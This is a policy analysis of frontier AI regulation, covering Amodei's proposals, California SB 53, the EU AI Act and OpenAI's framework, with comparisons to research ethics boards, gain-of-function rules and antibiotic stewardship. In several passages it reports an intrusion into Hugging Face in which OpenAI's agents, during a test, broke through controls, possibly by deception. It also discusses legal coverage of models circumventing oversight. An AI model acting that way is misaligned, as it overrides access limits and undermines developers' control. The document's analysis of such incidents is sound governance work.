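Review bodies may have taken part in these decisions privately. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions and could have recommended the delay. But the published accounts do not appear to mention the officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they do not connect OpenAI's proposals with its Safety Advisory Group or its board's safety committee. The public record shows that executives announced these decisions, but not whether they made them alone.

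### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that protect their own position. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic was calling for brakes on AI development while it remained a front-runner. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules protect established companies instead of the public. It named restrictions on open-source models as the first part of Amodei's programme. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers.

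Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. In a post copied by the newsletter archive The Code, he noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. His November plan also covers only frontier developers.

This is a good answer for small companies. It is also some evidence that the largest ones are not acting out of self-interest, since a capability limit stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. The answer is weaker for a large developer that publishes its models' weights, because nobody can recall a published model if it later fails a test.

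Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that the regulator could become the weak point. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Those measures would help if the federal regulator were too lenient, but they would do little to stop it from abusing its power to block models.

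### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law. Regulators would be suspicious because two airlines that agreed to run fewer flights could have the same payoff table as in the invented example, with higher profits for both if both held back. A safety agreement differs in that it prevents harm to everyone else, and a regulator would have to judge whether that benefit was real.

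An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Developers may avoid even lawful cooperation because they do not know where the legal limits are. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports such worries inside the companies and quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what the law allows.

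Governments could remove much of the uncertainty about whether developers can legally cooperate on safety. Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress create a legal safe harbour for safety work, or copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Regulators could also announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. In September, Amodei asked for limited exemptions of this kind. His proposed law would largely avoid the problem, because developers would be following a common rule instead of a private agreement.

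### Rivals abroad and the case against a general slowdown

InfoCom reported that President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. In the example, an agreement between A and B would be worth less if a third developer, C, could ignore it.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights from theft, and take stronger measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. He thinks a larger lead would allow American companies to be more careful. thezvi agrees and thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei believes.

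Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every new American model lost 60 to 90 days to the waiting period and Chinese developers did not slow down, a lead of that size would last two to six generations of models. A law would therefore gain some time, but eventually it would need either effective export controls or an agreement with China. Amodei supports seeking an agreement, though he accepts that an authoritarian government might secretly break it. So far, the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

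Trump has also played down wider concerns about AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, does not think the industry needs a general slowdown. Both would rather companies managed the danger themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

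Amodei welcomed the accord but replied that one company abandoning its promises could endanger the public. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's objection that, without shared standards, developers that take more care fall behind. Self-regulation would be enough if careful developers lost little business to careless ones, or if the danger stayed inside each company. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that the danger does not stay inside each company. It is harder to judge how much business careful developers lose, because developers rarely publish what a delay has cost them.

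Other critics think the proposals do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a full stop because he believes developers can build AI safely and that the benefits are large. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he is confident about safety or say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

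## What the law requires developers to assess

California and the European Union require developers to assess some of the dangers of their most capable models. California's law covers a few kinds of sudden disaster. EU law covers harm to society as a whole, which could include lost jobs, but developers have considerable freedom to decide which of the less familiar harms need a full assessment.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

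Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The text of the law, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three conditions for a catastrophic risk:

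1. It is foreseeable and material that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
2. A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

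The law excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from sources other than general-purpose AI models. A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot already provides it. However, the law does not stop a developer from considering rivals' models when it decides how strong its safeguards should be.

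### What the single-incident rule leaves out

Harm that builds up over many incidents does not meet the definition, however large the total. If a model contributed to 100 separate accidents that killed three people each, 300 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The law does not define "single incident", so the term might cover a coordinated campaign by one group of agents.

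Some sudden harms also fall outside the law. A market crash caused by trading agents from ten developers could wipe out billions of dollars in an hour, but the kinds of conduct covered by the third condition don't include ordinary trades.

A narrow definition is useful because a developer can tell fairly easily whether a danger is on the list, and a prosecutor can tell whether the developer ignored it. A duty to assess every effect on society might produce long, vague reports and be impossible to enforce.

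From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not require the department to review which harms count as catastrophic.

### Internal use, audits and incidents in California

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. The law mostly makes a developer's own commitments legally binding. It does not set the thresholds or require any review body to have a veto. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

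The law explicitly requires developers to assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot see these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules while amending the bill. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

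Lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement. An earlier draft would have made developers hire outside auditors every year from 2030 to check compliance with their own safety rules, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, so it can probably comply while using very few.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The intrusion into Hugging Face may not have qualified. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no public sign of a billion-dollar loss. Without either, it would qualify only if a model used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke through controls, but whether they did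 so by deception is debatable. The state keeps such reports confidential, and its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymized.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act definition published by the European Commission, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

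The European Commission explains the legal term "systemic risk" as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. In everyday speech, the term means a risk to a whole system, such as banking. One model that helped a terrorist make a new disease could meet the legal definition, even without any interaction between products. If millions of old, cheap chatbots produced large amounts of misleading text, the harm might not qualify because it would not depend on advanced capabilities.

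The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission lists the EU figure as under review.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the systemic risks from developing, selling or using them. The duty began on 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office could enforce it for new models from August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a European Commission announcement reposted by AICEP, Portugal's trade agency.

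### Whether EU law covers internal use

Unlike California's law, the EU AI Act does not clearly cover models that only the developer's staff use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question but argues that most internal use should be covered. A developer that gives a model the tools and permissions to do practical work usually builds it into a larger system, and the Act can treat that step as placing the model on the market.

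Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research interprets the Act's research exemption as covering only systems built and used solely for scientific research.

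Even on Apollo's reading, the Act would not cover training and experiments before a model's first use. The EU's assessment duties may therefore not have applied to the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same test, was already on sale.

### Four required risks and a longer list

Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that do not sign it must prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security, and does not list Meta.

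The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, tells developers to find systemic risks in two ways. Four risks always need an assessment:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

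The developer must also list other possible risks. The Code gives many examples, including concentration of power and threats to economic security, democratic processes, public mental health and the environment. For each risk, the developer considers whether it meets the legal definition and what could cause it. Possible causes include collusion or conflict between AI models, so a developer could use this step to examine a market of interacting agents.

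If the developer decides that a risk on its list is systemic, it must treat that risk much like the four required ones. It must:

1. write scenarios that show how the harm could happen
2. gather evidence from outside the model, such as market analyses and forecasts
3. test the model
4. estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable
5. add safeguards and repeat the assessment if it is not

The developer must complete this process before it puts the model on the market, and watch for problems afterwards. It must also give the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

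The main weakness is that developers decide which risks stay on the list. A developer can consider economic security, find that the danger does not depend on its model's advanced capabilities, and assess it no further. The AI Office can object, but the public sees at most a summary, and the developer may not have to publish one. Where scientific data are poor, the Code asks developers to take current rates of adoption and development into account. A developer that followed this closely could not dismiss job losses merely because they had not yet appeared in national statistics.

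The Code also sets shorter deadlines than California does for some incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. The Code has no billion-dollar threshold, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face is much more likely to be reportable, provided the Act covers the model.

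### Who must be responsible

Samwald and colleagues divide the work inside a developer into four jobs. A company that assigns them as follows can presume it meets this part of the Code, although other arrangements may be acceptable.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Manage the risks day to day | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
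| Support and monitor that work | An executive who is not responsible for research or products |
| Tell the board whether the system is adequate | An internal audit team or its equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

The third job addresses a conflict of interest. An executive with a launch deadline has a reason to accept a weak safety assessment, while a separate risk officer has less to lose from a delay. The Code also asks the board to make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the company must not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

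None of the four jobs includes the power to block a release. A board committee could oversee every step of the process but could stop a launch only if the company's own rules allowed it to.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A company can abandon it without breaking any law, whereas a company that leaves the EU's code must still comply with the Act.

### How OpenAI turned the laws into its own rules

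OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its work on the most serious risks. The table compares the new framework's own definition of systemic risk with the two laws.

| OpenAI's wording | Californian law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risks" | The same test | Actual or reasonably foreseeable harm, or wide reach |
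| "severe harm" | Numerical thresholds | A "significant impact", which may be a lower bar |
| "development, storage, use, or deployment" | The same four activities | Development, placing on the market and use |
| "our most advanced frontier models" | Any model above 10²⁶ operations | Models with high-impact capabilities |
| "greater than 50 fatalities" | Deaths or serious injuries | No threshold |
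| "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No threshold |
| "a single incident" | The same limit | No such limit |

OpenAI took most of this definition from California but left out serious injuries. A chemical release that killed ten people and badly injured 60 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The difference may not matter much, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm and says elsewhere that "systemic" covers the risks in both laws.

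The EU's wider language has had less effect on the definition, which does not mention public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI's framework covers four categories of risk, the same four that the Code always requires. It does not discuss economic security or explain whether OpenAI considered and rejected it. The framework is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

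EU law led OpenAI to bring back one subject it had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but its new framework includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. But OpenAI has set no risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls for model evaluations of every systemic risk a developer identifies.

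OpenAI seems to cover internal use more narrowly than California does. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. California names circumventing oversight as one example of the risks from internal use. Another such risk is that an employee could use an unreleased model to design a weapon.

The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the EU. The Safety and Security Committee receives material changes to the framework. The Code recommends having an executive who monitors risk independently of research and products, but the public text does not name one.

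### Applying both laws to a cyberattack and lost jobs

If a developer foresees that its next model could contribute to a cyberattack costing $2 billion, EU law requires it to assess that risk, as it does for all cyberattack risks. Whether California law requires an assessment depends on who directs the attack and what losses make up the $2 billion.

Suppose also that employers use AI to cut 100,000 jobs a year for five years. If each job paid $50,000, the lost wages would reach $25 billion a year by the end of the fifth year. The table applies the definitions to this case and to several versions of the attack.

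| Effect | California | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks without human oversight and destroys $2 billion of property | Covered | Always assessed |
| Criminals direct the model at every step and destroy $2 billion of property | Probably not covered, because people supervise the model | Always assessed |
| An agent destroys $0.8 billion of property and its victims lose $1.2 billion in sales | Not covered unless lost sales count as property | Always assessed |
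| Twenty unrelated attacks cost $100 million each | Not covered | Always assessed |
| Employers cut 500,000 jobs over five years | Not covered | Considered, then assessed if the developer finds the risk systemic |

The gaps in California's coverage of cyberattacks may be smaller in practice, because a developer that tests whether a model can hack on its own will also learn a lot about how the model could help criminals.

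Job losses fall outside California's definition for three separate reasons. They do not come from a single incident, wages are probably not property, and replacing a worker is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Removing the single-incident rule alone would therefore not bring job losses into review.

Under EU law, whether the definition applies depends on why employers made the cuts. If they waited for a new model that could do a whole job, the risk could well be specific to that model's advanced capabilities. If they could have made the same cuts with a model from two years earlier, the developer could reasonably conclude that the definition did not apply.

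The Code covers risks "stemming from the model", so even if the developer decided to assess the job losses, it could still argue that most of them don't stem from its model because employers would have made those cuts with a rival's.

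## Research ethics boards and the rule on long-range effects

In the United States, an institutional review board decides whether a study may use human subjects. The board weighs the risks to those people, but federal regulations keep it from considering harm that may result when others use the findings. Stanford University created a separate review to cover that harm in AI research. In biology, the government requires institutions to consider such harm when an experiment could make a virus or another biological agent more dangerous.

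### How an institutional review board works

The present system grew out of research scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men's syphilis untreated. In July 1974, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its Belmont Report (1979) set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

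*Protection Of Human Subjects*, a set of regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services, requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, at least one a nonscientist, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The rest can be colleagues of the researchers whose work they review, though members cannot vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest.

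A project needs review if it is research and involves living people. Research means a systematic investigation intended to produce general knowledge. People are involved if the researchers treat, question or observe them, or use their identifiable private information. The regulations apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Some low-risk studies get a quicker review or are exempt.

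The board reviews one study at a time. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and can suspend it later if the researchers break the board's conditions or a participant unexpectedly suffers serious harm. The institution's leaders can block a study that the board approved, but they cannot approve one that it rejected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such veto over the company's leadership.

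Most AI research never goes before an ethics board. If a computer scientist studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour, boards such as Stanford's do not regard the work as research on people (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021).

### The rule and its origin

Before approving a study, a board must find that the risks to participants are reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulations, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The regulation's example of such an effect is a change in public policy.

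The clause dates from regulations the department issued in 1981. The Belmont Report had said that new knowledge can bring long-term risks as well as benefits, but it left the wider society to consider them. The clause is consistent with that, though it does not state a reason.

Under the rule, boards also count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but do not count harm from that knowledge against it. In a study of which borrowers are likely to default, for instance, a board could count the value of better predictions but not the loans that banks might later refuse. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, points out that this treats knowledge as always good. He doubts that the rule's writers believed that, and suggests that the narrow wording makes a difficult job more manageable.

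The federal clause bars boards only from counting long-range effects as risks of a study. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* also instructs boards not to count them as benefits.

### Harm during a study

Hausman separates harm caused by carrying out a study from harm caused by its findings. A volunteer in a vaccine trial might infect a relative, which would be harm of the first kind. The intrusion into Hugging Face was also of this kind, since it came from running a test and not from anything OpenAI learned.

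The long-range rule covers only the use of findings, so it does not settle what a board should do about the infected relative. In HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, an advisory committee noted that few provisions in the regulations address people outside a study. Researchers must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, and boards must consider risks to fetuses and newborns. The committee found that boards nevertheless commonly consider harm to other people as a logical extension of their work.

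The rule on long-range effects can be awkward to apply. At the University of Wisconsin Medical School, doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient to keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The ethics board limited its discussion to the patient, but only after it was assured that others knew about the wider danger.

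The danger could therefore still get some examination even if the board follows its rules. But the regulations do not guarantee that anyone outside the board will have the authority to stop the operation, even if they know about the danger.

### Arguments for and against the narrow remit

One reason to bar boards from considering long-range effects is to protect academic freedom. Suppose economists want to interview employers about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce hiring. If the board could count effects on public policy as risks, members who favoured a higher wage could reject the study because they feared its result. The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example of a long-range effect, which suggests that its drafters may have had this danger in mind.

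Boards may also lack the competence to judge long-range effects. A board that understands the side effects of a drug may know little about how a discovery will affect the economy in 20 years. Hausman adds that boards have no way to coordinate their decisions, so boards at two universities could reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of research.

He also argues that whether a study has human participants is a poor basis for deciding when boards should protect everyone else. Nanotechnology research, for example, can endanger the public without involving any volunteers. Boards would be overwhelmed if they had to review all such research, but if they covered only studies with volunteers, another body would have to assess the same dangers in the rest.

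Consent is a further difficulty because a volunteer can accept a known risk, perhaps in return for treatment, but a stranger usually gets no choice. Hausman thinks strangers therefore need stricter protection, and that a committee handling both groups might apply one standard to everyone. Protecting outsiders could also conflict with fairness to participants. For example, a board concerned about volunteers' families might prefer people without children, or poor people, whose lost earnings would be smaller.

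Hausman was answering a 2006 article by Resnik and Sharp, who argued the opposite on the basis of the general duty to avoid doing harm. They proposed limiting the extra work with simple rules, such as ignoring people whom the research does not directly affect. Hausman concedes that anyone doing this work would need some such rules, so the difficulty of drawing a line is not an argument against boards in particular.

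His case is convincing on who should set policy for research as a whole. It is a weaker defence of the system at the time, because he wanted representative institutions to set that policy and acknowledged that they had not yet done so. Giving societal questions to a better-suited body works only if that body can influence the decision. Keeping developers' research on jobs apart from their release reviews has the same weakness, because the research may not influence the decision to release.

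The objection about academic freedom applies mainly to letting a committee forbid research. Researchers keep much more freedom if they are instead asked to describe a possible harm and reduce it where they can.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues built the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) around that kind of request. They worked with a Stanford institute that funds AI research, because most of the university's AI projects don't need an ethics board's approval, but many need funding. They modelled the ESR partly on an ethics review programme that Microsoft's research division set up in 2013.

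A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The researchers attach a statement to their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then propose principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. One represents the broad field of the research and another brings a different perspective. The panel then meets to discuss the most difficult cases.
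4. The panel recommends some projects immediately and asks other researchers to respond to its concerns. The exchange continues in writing or in meetings until the researchers have a suitable plan.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding programme, which holds back the money until the process ends. The programme makes the final decision.

The panellists came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. All were Stanford academics, so the panel did not include the people who might bear the risks. Bernstein and colleagues called it an obvious limitation that community members did not help design the process.

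The statement covers the effects that an institutional review board must leave out. Researchers have to consider what would happen if someone else built on their work or a company outside their control copied it. In early statements, some researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers then required a plan for reducing each risk.

The panel reviewing one large project to build AI tutors asked whether schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers. The researchers cited evidence that teaching was among the jobs least likely to be lost to AI, and promised to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room. A review of a single project can therefore consider effects on employment. But the promise applied only to the researchers' own design, and a company could still use their published methods in a classroom without a teacher.

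Another team wanted to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes and recognised that authoritarian governments could use its models for surveillance. It argued that the project's marginal risk was small because such governments already had the resources to build their own models. The panellists replied that the team was assuming those governments would find other datasets more attractive. They suggested gathering evidence about current surveillance but did not require a response before recommending the project.

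### What the first year of results can show

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for further discussion of all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones (29%), a total of 16 proposals (39%). It eventually supported every proposal, so its influence came from changing projects.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and received answers for 23. Of those who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the process again.

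These results are encouraging for a new requirement that delays funding, but they are weak evidence that the research became safer. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not answer, the share of projects influenced would fall from 58% to about 38%. Researchers may also count a small change as influence, or credit the review for something they would have done anyway.

The study had no control group and no measure of what researchers thought beforehand. A few participants had applied to the programme because it included the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. A stronger test would send a random half of the proposals through the review and have independent experts compare the final research plans without knowing which proposals had been reviewed.

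Evidence on ethics review at AI conferences, which usually begins after the research is complete, is also limited. In 2021, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of papers flagged for ethical problems and later resubmitted, notes that earlier work did not examine whether such reviews shape research.

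### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. For instance, biologists have altered bird flu viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin. An altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone could copy the method to make a weapon.

US policies on this research, which date from 2012, required institutions to consider whether others could misuse the results. The 2024 version divided the research into two categories. *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance*, the federal instructions for that version, provided for a further review at department level for Category 2, which covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

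The rules changed again in 2026. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" research if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at one of seven outcomes, achieves one or has a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts.
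- It could cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

The second condition covers much more than illness. A surge of patients that overwhelmed hospitals would qualify, and trade losses in an important farm product could too. Smaller effects on farming, tourism and health care could qualify in combination. The definition also includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that could itself enable harm, so misuse by an outsider counts even if nothing physical leaves the laboratory.

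Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project only has the potential to meet them, the lead researcher must work with a committee at the institution to analyse its risks and benefits and plan how to prevent a dangerous result. Safeguards can include stronger cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory and limits on what the researchers share. A federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

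The institution's committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The government encourages institutions to add local residents but does not require them to. The federal body must draw on a wider range of experts, including specialists in ethics, law enforcement and public health.

A project reaches the committee only if someone recognises the danger, and the researcher makes that judgement first. Each year, the federal body may therefore audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

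### US policy since May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in which he accused the Biden administration of insufficient oversight. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

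The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended work on hold until the agency had issued detailed requirements and the federal review body had been set up.

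The policy gives agencies 180 days to publish their guidance in one part and 120 days in another. NIH used the shorter period, which ended on 17 November 2026. It is unclear whether NIH met that deadline or whether the suspended projects have resumed.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it and traced most of the seven outcomes to a 2004 report on the misuse of biology. The American Society for Microbiology warned that broad prohibitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules worried about vague wording.

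The critics have a point about the wording. The policy bans funding for dangerous research outright, but a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm to society, so it is unclear whether a large enough benefit could exempt a project from the ban.

The policy also leaves two large gaps. Institutions that receive no federal money need not follow it, although ignoring it may hurt their chances of getting funding later. It also does not prohibit research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

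### What decided whether outside harm counted

| Review | Does harm from the use of findings count? | What decided this |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | No | A federal regulation excludes it from the board's responsibility |
| Ethics and Society Review | Yes | The organisers asked about it, and a funder agreed to withhold money until the review ended |
| Dual-use review | Yes, for research that could have one of the listed outcomes | Federal policy defines the harm and makes review a condition of funding |

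The committees differ on whether they consider outside harm because their written remits differ. Control over money does not explain the difference, because federal funding also brings a study before an institutional review board. Expertise explains little of it, since academics serve on all three kinds of committee and none can predict the distant future. The government was probably more willing to include outside harm in dual-use review because the list of dangerous outcomes is short, whereas institutional review boards handle many kinds of study, including surveys and surgery.

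Even a committee with a broad remit reviews one project at a time. Suppose five laboratories each publish one of the five steps needed to make a virus spread more easily. Each project might pass review because its step is harmless without the other four, but anyone who read all five papers would have the complete method.

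## Physicians' review of antibiotic use and hospital costs

In many hospitals, specialists check other doctors' antibiotic prescriptions, partly to protect people other than the patient. In the United States in the 1970s, doctors checked whether patients whose bills the government paid needed to be in hospital. Those checks saved the government some money, but about half of the savings came from higher charges to other patients.

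### How one patient's antibiotics can harm another

An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves resistant ones with less competition. These can multiply and spread to other people, whom the same drug may then fail to cure. Resistance is therefore partly an external cost, because the patient gets the benefit of treatment while other people bear some of the harm. According to *Management of intra-abdominal infections*, a set of treatment recommendations, prescribing can affect the risk of resistant infection in both the patient and "the broader environment".

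*Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and can kill, harms other patients more directly. *Effects of Antibiotic Stewardship Program on Antibiotic Consumption* explains that antibiotics disturb the gut bacteria that normally limit its growth, and that an infected patient can then pass it to others. In South Korea's tertiary hospitals, which treat the most complex cases, infections rose from 1.0 to 5.1 per 10,000 patient-days between 2008 and 2020.

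Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients each take an antibiotic for three extra days as a precaution. The extra days prevent one relapse but lead to three resistant infections in other people. A doctor who thinks only of the patient has a small reason to prescribe the extra days. A reviewer who judges each prescription only by its effect on that patient would approve all 1,000. Nobody could trace any of the three infections to a particular prescription.

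Many prescriptions involve no such conflict. If a patient has a virus, an antibiotic does no good and may cause side effects, so stopping it is better for everyone. Doctors can therefore accept much of this review without putting strangers ahead of their patients. Refusing a drug is harder when it would help the patient slightly but the hospital wants to keep it effective for others.

### How a hospital team reviews prescriptions

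Antibiotic stewardship is an organised effort to improve how doctors use antibiotics. A hospital's stewardship team usually includes a pharmacist and a doctor who specialises in infections.

Prior approval requires a doctor to get the team's permission before using certain drugs. With audit and feedback, the doctor starts the treatment, and the team later recommends continuing, changing or stopping it. DiDiodato and McArthur (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, studied daily audits at a 339-bed hospital in Barrie, Ontario. The team there reviewed all intravenous antibiotics and certain oral ones after 48 hours. By then, laboratory tests may have identified the bacterium, so the team often knows more than the doctor did at the start.

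Prior approval can prevent even the first dose of an unnecessary antibiotic, but a delay is dangerous for a patient with a severe infection. Audit avoids the delay but usually depends on persuading the doctor to change the prescription.

A German hospital both restricted drugs such as colistin, which doctors keep for infections that resist other treatment, and sent a team on regular ward rounds. Patients with abdominal infections then took antibiotics for 4.8 days on average, down from 6.1, according to *Antimicrobial stewardship implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In Nepal, infection specialists trained doctors at three hospitals to lead reviews of their colleagues' prescriptions. *Protocols, policies and practices for antimicrobial stewardship in hospitalized patients* reports that intravenous treatment for wounds and burns fell from 10.1 to 8.8 days.

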